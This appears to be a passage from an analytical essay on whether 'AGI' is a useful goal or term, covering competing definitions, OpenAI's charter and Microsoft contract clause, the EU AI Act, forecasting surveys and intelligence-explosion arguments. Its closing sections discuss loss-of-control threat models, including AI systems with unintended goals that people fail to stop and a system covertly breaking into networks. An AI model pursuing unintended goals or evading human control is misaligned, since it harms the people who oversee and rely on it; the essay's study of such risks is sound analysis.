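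Goldfeder and colleagues' goal, superhuman adaptable intelligence, requires a system that can learn to exceed humans at any human task and can adapt to other tasks "that have utility". They would measure it by how fast the system acquires new skills. They consider fixed lists of abilities pointless because the number of possible skills is effectively unlimited. They say their definition is closest to Chollet's, but they reject his advice to measure progress against humans.

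They suggest two methods for building it but require neither. In self-supervised learning, a system finds structure in unlabelled data, for instance by predicting a missing part from the rest. A world model lets a system simulate the results of an action before taking it.

They are less hopeful about models that produce text one word at a time, because errors build up. If each word is right with probability 1 − e, and mistakes are independent and never corrected, the chance that all n words are right is (1 − e)^n. With an error rate of 1%, that chance is 37% after 100 words and less than 1% after 500. But a model can notice and correct mistakes, and by late 2026 language models were writing proofs and programs far longer than 500 words.

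Taken literally, the definition is not feasible. Many adults can play noughts and crosses perfectly, so no system could exceed them at it. The wording "match or exceed" would solve this problem. Goldfeder and colleagues also say that their definition avoids the difficulty of mastering too many tasks at once because it requires a system only to adapt. This helps, because a system can learn a task when someone needs it, but it doesn't avoid the no-free-lunch theorem, which is about learning. The restriction to human tasks and useful ones does avoid the theorem, and definitions of AGI can include a similar restriction.

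Goldfeder and colleagues' proposed goal, superhuman adaptable intelligence, is hard to reconcile with their argument for specialisation. If one AI folds proteins and another folds laundry, and each can do only its own job, neither meets the definition, because neither can adapt to every human task. The definition fits only the underlying learner that can become either specialist, and most people would call that learner general. "Superhuman" also requires a comparison with people, although they want to stop using people as the benchmark.

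Learning speed could be measured in hours, examples or computing power. A system that learns a game from ten examples in a week is slower than one that plays a million simulated games in an hour, but it needs far less experience. Extra chips can shorten the time without improving the method. A system with the answers already built in would appear to learn instantly. Chollet's measure avoids this problem by counting prior knowledge.

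Goldfeder and colleagues added a usefulness condition to exclude an endless supply of pointless tasks. They admit they have not defined utility, and mention economic value and agreement within society as options. They leave the choice to others because they consider it "largely orthogonal" to their argument. But the choice can determine which system is better. Suppose system X takes 2 days to learn a typical commercial task and 30 days to learn a typical conservation task, while system Y takes 10 days to learn either.

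| How utility is decided | Weight of commercial tasks | X's average | Y's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| By economic value | 90% | 4.8 days | 10 days |
| By a public vote | 50% | 16 days | 10 days |

X is about twice as fast as Y by economic value, but Y is faster if the public gives both kinds of task equal weight. If utility means economic value, the proposal also faces the objections to OpenAI's definition, including Goldfeder and colleagues' own objection that the set of tasks to test keeps growing. Calling the choice of how to measure utility orthogonal is a good example of presuming value-neutrality.

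### Other goals by the same standards

Critics of AGI have suggested several other replacements, and the three standards apply to them too. The last row of the table is for comparison.

| Goal | Feasible? | Consistent? | Measurable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman adaptable intelligence | Yes, if matching humans is enough | Only if one learner can become many specialists | Not until someone defines utility and speed |
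| Specific capabilities | Depends on the item, but researchers can find out | Yes | Yes |
| Several goals at once | Yes, if each goal is | Yes, though they compete for resources | Each goal separately |
| Benefiting people | Yes | Disputed, because people want different things | One product at a time |
| AGI as a stated list of human abilities | Yes | Yes, apart from the word "general" | Yes, with some judgement |

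Specific capabilities are the best replacement for AGI as a goal. A group of hospitals might ask for a program that finds 95% of the tumours in scans from hospitals outside its training data, with fewer false alarms than their radiologists raise. Everyone would know what the goal was and how close the developers had come. Togelius recommends goals of this kind, as do Blili-Hamelin and colleagues.

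People may leave the most valuable abilities off a list of specific goals. In 2015, few researchers would have asked for a program that could follow written instructions for a new task, and those who worked on translation, summaries and question answering as separate problems had less reason to build one model for all three. Specific goals also don't stop researchers from chasing benchmark scores, because progress on such goals is usually measured with a score.

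A definition of AGI like the one from Hendrycks and colleagues passes almost as well, since it is also a list of specific capabilities, with a total score added. Someone who accepts the list but objects to the name "AGI" should therefore object mainly to the total and to what people infer from it.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues propose "the support and benefit of human beings" as the field's overall goal, if it must have a single one. People disagree about what benefits them at least as much as they disagree about intelligence, so by the paper's own reasoning this phrase could also create an illusion of consensus. They answer that established ways exist to check whether a technology meets people's needs, and that democratic procedures could help decide what the common good requires. But those checks apply to a particular product and its users, so using them means setting specific goals again.

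Pursuing several goals at once protects a field from committing entirely to a mistake. Researchers could easily make one. In the AAAI survey, 62% said that at least half of a system with human-level reasoning would have to use symbolic methods, which work with explicit rules and logic, but systems built mainly on neural networks have since disproved famous conjectures.

Whether to spread computing power more evenly depends on how results grow with scale. Suppose a field has 100 units of computing power, and a project's results equal the square root of the units it receives. Ten projects with 10 units each would produce about 32 in total, while a single project with all 100 would produce 10. But if no project works with fewer than 50 units, the ten small ones would produce nothing. Large language models have been closer to the second situation, since small models couldn't do much of the work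 that large ones now do. A field that wanted several goals might therefore do better to fund two or three large projects and many small ones than to give every project an equal share. The argument for having many goals is only against making AGI the sole goal, so one of the large projects could still aim at it.

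## What would change for contracts, forecasts and arguments about risk?

A research field can pursue a loosely defined goal for decades, but a contract that ends when AGI arrives needs someone to decide whether it has arrived. Aguilera Briones argues that nobody can settle contractual rights or regulatory triggers that depend on AGI until its definition is fixed, but that research on the behavior and risks of AI systems can proceed without the term. Forecasters also need a definition, but they can choose their own.

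### OpenAI's promise to step aside

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It promised that if another "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing and start assisting that project. It left the details to case-by-case agreements, but said a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

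To apply the promise, OpenAI would have to estimate the chance that a rival will soon build AGI, which the charter defines as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Suppose a rival has a 60% chance of building a system within two years that does most office work better than people, but only a 10% chance of building one that also does most nursing, farming and construction better. The promise would take effect if "work" means only office work, but not if it includes physical work, and the charter doesn't specify which.

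The promise also covers only a project that gets close to AGI "before we do". OpenAI's president has said it is reasonable to feel that the AGI era began with the company's own model, so OpenAI could argue that no rival can now get there first and that the promise no longer applies.

In *Our principles*, a new statement OpenAI published in April 2026, Altman (2026) does not repeat the promise. He expects periods when OpenAI will need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. Euronews (2026) took the omission to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside. However, the charter on OpenAI's website still contained the promise in June, so it is unclear whether the company has withdrawn it. The new principles use the terms "AGI", "truly general AI" and "superintelligence" without defining any of them.

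OpenAI could have made the same promise without mentioning AGI. For example, it could have promised to step aside if a safer project was more likely than not to automate most AI research within two years. OpenAI knows what AI research involves, so it could judge this more easily than it could judge the whole economy. But a better definition of AGI would fix only part of the promise, because OpenAI would still have to decide whether a competitor was "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious", and it would have an obvious reason to decide that it wasn't.

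### The AGI clause in the Microsoft agreement

When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to pay its costs. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the "pre-AGI" condition over the next seven years.

The 36-page contract became public as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. According to techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), the contract defines AGI in almost the same words as the charter. But when OpenAI publicly announced the investment, it described AGI as a system that could master a field "to the world-expert level", and master more fields than any one human. A system could do most paid work, much of which is routine, without being a world expert in anything, and a system with expert knowledge of fifty sciences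 might be no use in most jobs.

In late 2023 OpenAI said that the six members of its nonprofit board would decide when it had attained AGI. Microsoft's licences would not cover any system the board judged to be AGI. Anthony Casey, a law professor at the University of Chicago, told VentureBeat that it was unusual for a board to decide something so operational, but he saw no legal obstacle. Naming a decision-maker is a common way to manage a vague term, but it makes the outcome depend on who holds the post. Within weeks, the board had dismissed Altman, he had returned as chief executive, and five of the six members had left the board.

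Casey also expected that the arrangement could lead to a "big dispute", because Microsoft's interest in profit might conflict with the nonprofit's mission. A declaration of AGI would have cut Microsoft off from OpenAI's most valuable technology, which gave Microsoft a reason to want it late and OpenAI a reason to want it early. Fletcher and Vu Khan suggest that a contractual threshold may reward parties for delaying, being vague about what systems can do, and gradually changing the definition, even if the technology stays the same. They also note that Musk claimed in his case that GPT-4 and two of its variants were already a form of AGI.

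An undisclosed 2023 contract reportedly added a financial test. The news site The Information reported on the contract in December 2024. In the account Willison quotes, the companies would treat AGI as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. The Decoder describes this as an addition to the old definition, so the systems also had to outperform humans at most commercially valuable work.

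Profit is a strange measure of intelligence, because a company could earn $100 billion from one drug designed by a narrow program, or give away a very general system and earn nothing. But the condition makes sense as a payment term. OpenAI's early investors had accepted a cap on their returns, and the condition prevented OpenAI from ending Microsoft's rights before its systems could generate those returns. It was still open to dispute, because the "ability" to generate a profit is different from an actual profit. Fletcher and Vu Khan ask how an AI would generate the profit, and whether it would have to create new economic value itself. If ordinary accounting is enough, they say, the condition just gives Microsoft a period, perhaps ten years, in which to benefit.

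### From an expert panel to a calendar

In October 2025 Microsoft (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft then owned roughly 27% of OpenAI's new for-profit company, a stake worth about $135 billion. The Decoder objected that the companies had not said who would be on the panel or what criteria it would use. In a joint statement with Microsoft the following February, OpenAI (2026) said only that the contractual definition and the process were unchanged.

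A panel reduces the conflict of interest, but the term "AGI" is still vague. Agüera y Arcas, Norvig and Chen would probably have verified AGI by early 2026, while Marcus, Bach and Walsh would have refused even after GPT-6 Astra came out. If the contract gave the panel no exact criteria, whoever chose its members could have decided the result.

A lot of money depended on that decision. If OpenAI owed Microsoft a fifth of its revenue until the panel verified AGI, and it earned $50 billion a year, each year the panel delayed would cost OpenAI $10 billion.

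In April 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced another revision, which replaced these conditions:

| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence for models and products | Through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, not exclusive |
| Cloud companies that could offer OpenAI's models to developers | Mainly Microsoft until AGI | Any |
| OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verified AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
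| Microsoft's access to confidential research methods | Until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first | No change announced |

The payments now continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison takes this to mean the AGI clause is dead, and OpenAI's president said in September that the term no longer affected the agreement.

Two companies with billions of dollars at stake found they could share revenue without deciding what AGI was. This doesn't show that the concept is incoherent, because people often replace a meaningful condition with a date that is easier to prove. For example, a farm lease may end on 1 November instead of "after the harvest", even though the meaning of "harvest" is clear.

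A date can't do everything the original clause was meant to do, though. OpenAI had said that Microsoft agreed to leave AGI technologies, and their governance, to the nonprofit "and the rest of humanity". The October 2025 terms had already removed much of that protection by extending Microsoft's licence to models developed after AGI, with safety guardrails. A licence could restore it by excluding systems with specific abilities that cause concern, such as the ability to carry out a year of AI research without human direction.

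### Rules that avoid the term

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates "general-purpose AI models", which it defines as models that display significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. This wording is as vague as most definitions of AGI. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines added a rough test. A model will usually qualify if training it took more than 10^23 computing operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. A model that only transcribes speech does not qualify, even if its training exceeded that threshold.

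The EU's AI Act imposes stricter duties on general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". A model can qualify if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, which the Act presumes if training took more than 10^25 operations. Because the Act compares models with other models, regulators don't have to decide whether a machine equals humans or which humans to use as a benchmark.

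Vagueness does less harm here than in the Microsoft contract. The threshold for generality is low, and the leading chatbots are far above it, so most disputes will concern less capable models. The test's main weakness is that computing power is only a proxy for ability. As training methods improve, a model just below the threshold can be more capable than an older one above it. The Commission can designate such a model anyway, but then it has to go back to judging capabilities.

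The Act depends on the idea that some systems have a wider range than others. That range doesn't have to come from a single capacity, so Gopnik could be right about human minds without affecting the Act. LeCun could also be right that humans are specialised, because the Act doesn't use humans as its standard of generality.

Companies' own safety rules list particular dangers. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks, sets thresholds in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" level in biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. It reaches that level in self-improvement if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as a very capable mid-career engineer assisting each of them would have in 2024.

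The word "meaningful" is vague too, and OpenAI judges its own models. But researchers can design an experiment around the biological threshold that compares novices who plan a harmless substitute task with the model's help to novices who use only a search engine. No comparable experiment would settle whether a model is AGI. A model could also cross the biological threshold while being bad at law, poetry and folding laundry, and it would be just as dangerous.

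### How wording moves a forecast

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023. Some estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others estimated when machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both questions were about what would be feasible, not what employers would adopt.

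| Milestone | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 50% date in the 2022 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task | 2027 | 2047 | 2060 |
| Every occupation | 2037 | 2116 | 2164 |

To get these dates, Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves.

A job is made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task could presumably do every job. Full automation of occupations should therefore be possible no later than full automation of tasks, or at least close to it, but the forecast put it 69 years later. Grace and colleagues don't know why, though they suggest several possible reasons. Before answering about all occupations, respondents had considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about real jobs may have made automation seem harder. Only the question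 about tasks came with an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Respondents may also have thought more about physical work when they read "occupations", or have answered about adoption rather than feasibility, despite the instructions.

The format of the question also mattered. Half the respondents gave the year by which they thought a milestone had a certain probability of arriving, and the other half gave the probability that it would arrive by a certain year. For machines that could do every task, the first group's date for a 50% chance was 2040 (17 years from 2023), and the second group's was 2057 (34 years from 2023).

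The vagueness of "AGI" doesn't explain either effect, because neither question used the term and both definitions were fairly exact. Forecasters who replace "AGI" with a clear definition will still get answers that depend on how they ask.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) presents more recent forecasts, which it collected in April and May 2026. Its panel includes AI experts and superforecasters, who are people with unusually good records of prediction. The institute did use the term AGI, and defined it as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

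- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile (by 2025 standards) on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks.
- It costs no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour.

Panellists then estimated the chance that more than half of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system existed. The median expert said 80%. Assuming it happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

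"Experts expect AGI by 2050" would be a misleading summary because it leaves out the 20% chance that the panel never agrees this century. Including that chance, the probability of AGI is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, by 2050 and 0.8 × 0.75, or 60%, by 2065. If the probability rises steadily between those years, it reaches 50% in about 2057. This is approximate, since the two medians may come from different people, but it suggests that adding the condition "if it happens" moves the date about seven years earlier.

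Comparing the newer survey with the 2023 one could also mislead us, because they used different definitions and asked different groups of experts. The 2023 date, 2047, was for every task. The newer date, 2050, is for a system that need not do any physical work, but the definition is stricter in other respects. The system must be on sale, beat very good professionals in every occupation it covers, and convince a majority of the panel. The later date therefore doesn't necessarily mean that experts became more pessimistic over three years of rapid progress. Among experts who answered the institute's question about AI's overall impact by 2040 in both 2025 and 2026, the expected impact rose slightly.

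A footnote in the institute's report gives a second definition, which dates the milestone to the year when a system on the market first outperforms the best human at nearly all non-physical work. A system that beat 95% of professionals at everything, but never the best one, would meet the main definition and fail this one. A system that beat the best person at everything except psychotherapy might meet the footnote's definition but fail the main one.

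### Forecasts that someone can check

Forecasters can at least find out that they were wrong when milestones are more specific. Researchers in the 2023 survey thought it would take 27 years before machines could solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI announced a solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, after about three years. We can't say how wrong the same researchers were about AGI, because people still disagree about whether it has arrived.

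The Forecasting Research Institute also asked about a benchmark from METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own. The benchmark measures the longest software tasks a model can complete at a chosen success rate, where a task's length is the time it takes a human expert. The median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of up to 3.4 hours. In May, while the survey was still open, an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours. Panellists can learn from a result like this within months.

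Other forecasters define a milestone by what an employer would choose. One such milestone is reached when a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. Fletcher and Vu Khan describe another, the "economic Turing test" proposed by Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann. An AI passes the test for a particular job if it does the work without revealing that it is an AI and the employer then decides to hire it. Mann would say that "transformative AI" had arrived when AI could pass the test for half of all jobs, weighted by the money involved.

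The milestone about software engineers is most useful to someone who wants to know how fast AI research might go, while Mann's is more useful to a finance ministry. A date for AGI wouldn't help either of them much, unless AGI reliably arrived together with what they cared about.

### Would the arrival of AGI change anything?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in 2025 that AGI is not a milestone. In their view, there is no threshold of ability at which AI would begin to have large effects on the world. Firms have to build products around a new ability, and workers, customers and regulators have to adapt, which can take decades. Businesses and governments would therefore learn very little about what to do from a company's announcement that it had built AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this with the first atomic bomb, which was unmistakable and had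 immediate consequences.

This is a different objection from vagueness. Even if everyone accepted the ten-part score from Hendrycks and colleagues, little might change on the day a model reached 100%. Financial markets barely reacted to Huang's announcement in September, which fits this view, although investors may not have believed him.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest for hospitals, schools and factories, where a new technology has to fit into existing work. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because owners first had to redesign buildings laid out around steam engines. The argument is weaker for AI research. An AI company can use a new model on the day it finishes training, without waiting for customers or regulators, and its staff already know how to work with such models. If any ability has fast effects, it is most likely to be the ability to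 do AI research.

Experts disagree about how much would change if AI could automate AI research. Some expected the resulting progress to transform the economy, and others were sceptical. Because the disagreement was so wide, METR (2025) worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on a pilot survey of eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters. Dropping the term AGI doesn't remove this disagreement, but it makes clear that people disagree about the consequences of a fairly specific ability.

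### No general intelligence, no explosion?

Many arguments about risk also rely on the idea that progress could suddenly accelerate. In his 2017 essay, Chollet described the standard version, in which someone builds a "seed AI" whose general problem-solving ability is slightly above a human's. It designs a better AI, which designs a better one still, until machines far surpass human intelligence. He then argued that intelligence is always specific to a kind of problem, so general intelligence does not exist. If he is right, the seed AI could not exist either.

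Yudkowsky replied to Chollet that humans are general enough in a world with patterns, regardless of what the no-free-lunch theorem implies about worlds without them. Chollet's argument uses "general" in two different senses. A seed AI needs only breadth like ours, not the universality that the theorem rules out.

The inference would fail even if Chollet's premise were true. A system that was good only at AI research could still design a better AI researcher. In his reply, published by MIRI, Yudkowsky says he now thinks less about seed AIs than about how much ability a system gains from more resources and further improvement. His example is two Go programs, neither of which anyone would call general. AlphaGo started from a large store of human games, but less than two years later AlphaGo Zero taught itself in three days, without any human games, to play far better than any human.

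To support his view that intelligence depends on civilisation, Chollet cited children who grew up without human company and never developed normal human intelligence. Yudkowsky answered that children have nearly always grown up among people, so natural selection did not favour brains that could develop normally without them. An engineer might still be able to build one that could. Yudkowsky added that civilisation had no outside teacher either ("we didn't learn from aliens"), and compared its history to AlphaGo Zero's practice against itself.

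The comparison with Go is limited because AlphaGo Zero had the exact rules and got a result at the end of each game, while an AI researcher may need weeks of computing to find out whether an idea works. So Chollet's claim that our surroundings limit us more than our brains do could still be right, and it is a better objection to an intelligence explosion than his claim about general intelligence.

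In a simple model, whether AI research leads to an explosion in ability depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find. Suppose an AI's first doubling in research ability takes 12 months, and the AI works twice as fast after each doubling. If each doubling takes 1.5 times as much work as the last, the second takes 9 months, the third takes less than 7, and the infinite series would finish within four years, though a limit such as a shortage of chips or electricity would stop it first. If each doubling takes three times as much work as the last, the second takes 18 months and the third takes 27, so there is no explosion.

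AI's uneven abilities also matter, and we can reason about their effects without knowing whether general intelligence exists. If a fifth of research time goes on tasks AI can't speed up, research can become at most five times as fast, even if AI does the rest instantly. In Epoch AI's October trials, models had trouble turning research ideas into workable experiments, which could hold back the whole process for as long as the problem lasts.

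We also don't need a theory of intelligence to expect further progress, as the blogger Scott Alexander has argued. Models given more computing power, more data and better training have improved on a wide range of tests. We can expect this to continue for a while without believing that the tests measure a single hidden quantity, just as people in the 1930s expected aircraft to get faster without a theory of "transport ability". This reasoning supports predictions about abilities that researchers have measured, over periods that are not too long, but not predictions about abilities that nobody has tested.

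### The risk argument with the word removed

People who worry about losing control of AI often argue in terms of AGI, but they can restate the argument in terms of specific abilities. The four most relevant are AI research, hacking, persuasion and long-term planning.

| Premise about AGI | Restated with specific abilities | Does it survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Companies will build AGI. | They will build systems that surpass experts in the four abilities. | Yes, as four forecasts |
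| AGI will make itself superintelligent. | A system that can do AI research will speed up AI research. | Yes, but by an unknown amount |
| A superintelligence will outdo people at everything. | A system will outdo people at whatever the four abilities allow. | Only in the narrower form |
| It may have goals that nobody intended. | A system that makes long-term plans may have goals that nobody intended. | Yes |
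| People will be unable to stop it. | People will fail to stop a system with these abilities. | Perhaps, but it needs an argument for each defence |

The premise about goals hardly changes, because a system needs only a narrow range of abilities to pursue the wrong objective. A bundle of separate abilities could also have a goal of its own, much as a company consisting of departments with different skills can pursue a plan for years. Yudkowsky similarly says it matters little whether we count a system as one agent or a hundred, if from outside it appears to act coherently towards a goal.

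If intelligence is a collection of abilities rather than a single quantity, the claim that a superintelligence would outdo people at everything is weakened the most. A machine with far more of a single quantity should find a way round almost any obstacle, but a machine with a collection of abilities might be brilliant at writing software and poor at guessing how a security guard will react. Anyone who predicts a takeover would then have to explain how the system would deal with each obstacle it was likely to meet.

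A narrower advantage could still be hard to defend against. Yudkowsky imagines showing someone in 1517 the design for an air conditioner. That person couldn't tell that it would cool a house, because nobody then knew how the temperature of a gas depends on its pressure. The designer needs to know this physics but doesn't have to be better at everything. Similarly, a system that knew more than any person about computer security might break into a network in a way its owners wouldn't recognise as an attack.

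Whether abilities develop together also changes the probabilities. Suppose each of the four abilities has a 50% chance of reaching a dangerous level by some date. If they always reach it together, there is a 50% chance that all four do and a 50% chance that none do. If they are independent, there is about a 6% chance that all four do and about a 94% chance that at least one does.

If sceptics are right that AGI is really a bundle of unrelated abilities, a takeover that requires all four abilities is a remote prospect, but a dangerous ability is more likely to arrive early and alone, in a system that nobody would call AGI. A criminal with a superb hacking program doesn't need it to be persuasive or to have plans of its own. The abilities that benchmarks measure have mostly risen together, with some unevenness, so the truth is probably somewhere between a bundle of unrelated abilities and a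 single general one. Even if abilities arrive separately, developers can combine the systems that have them.

For the same reason, a government that waits for AGI to arrive before taking precautions might act too late. It would do better to test for each dangerous ability separately and decide in advance what to do when a system has it.
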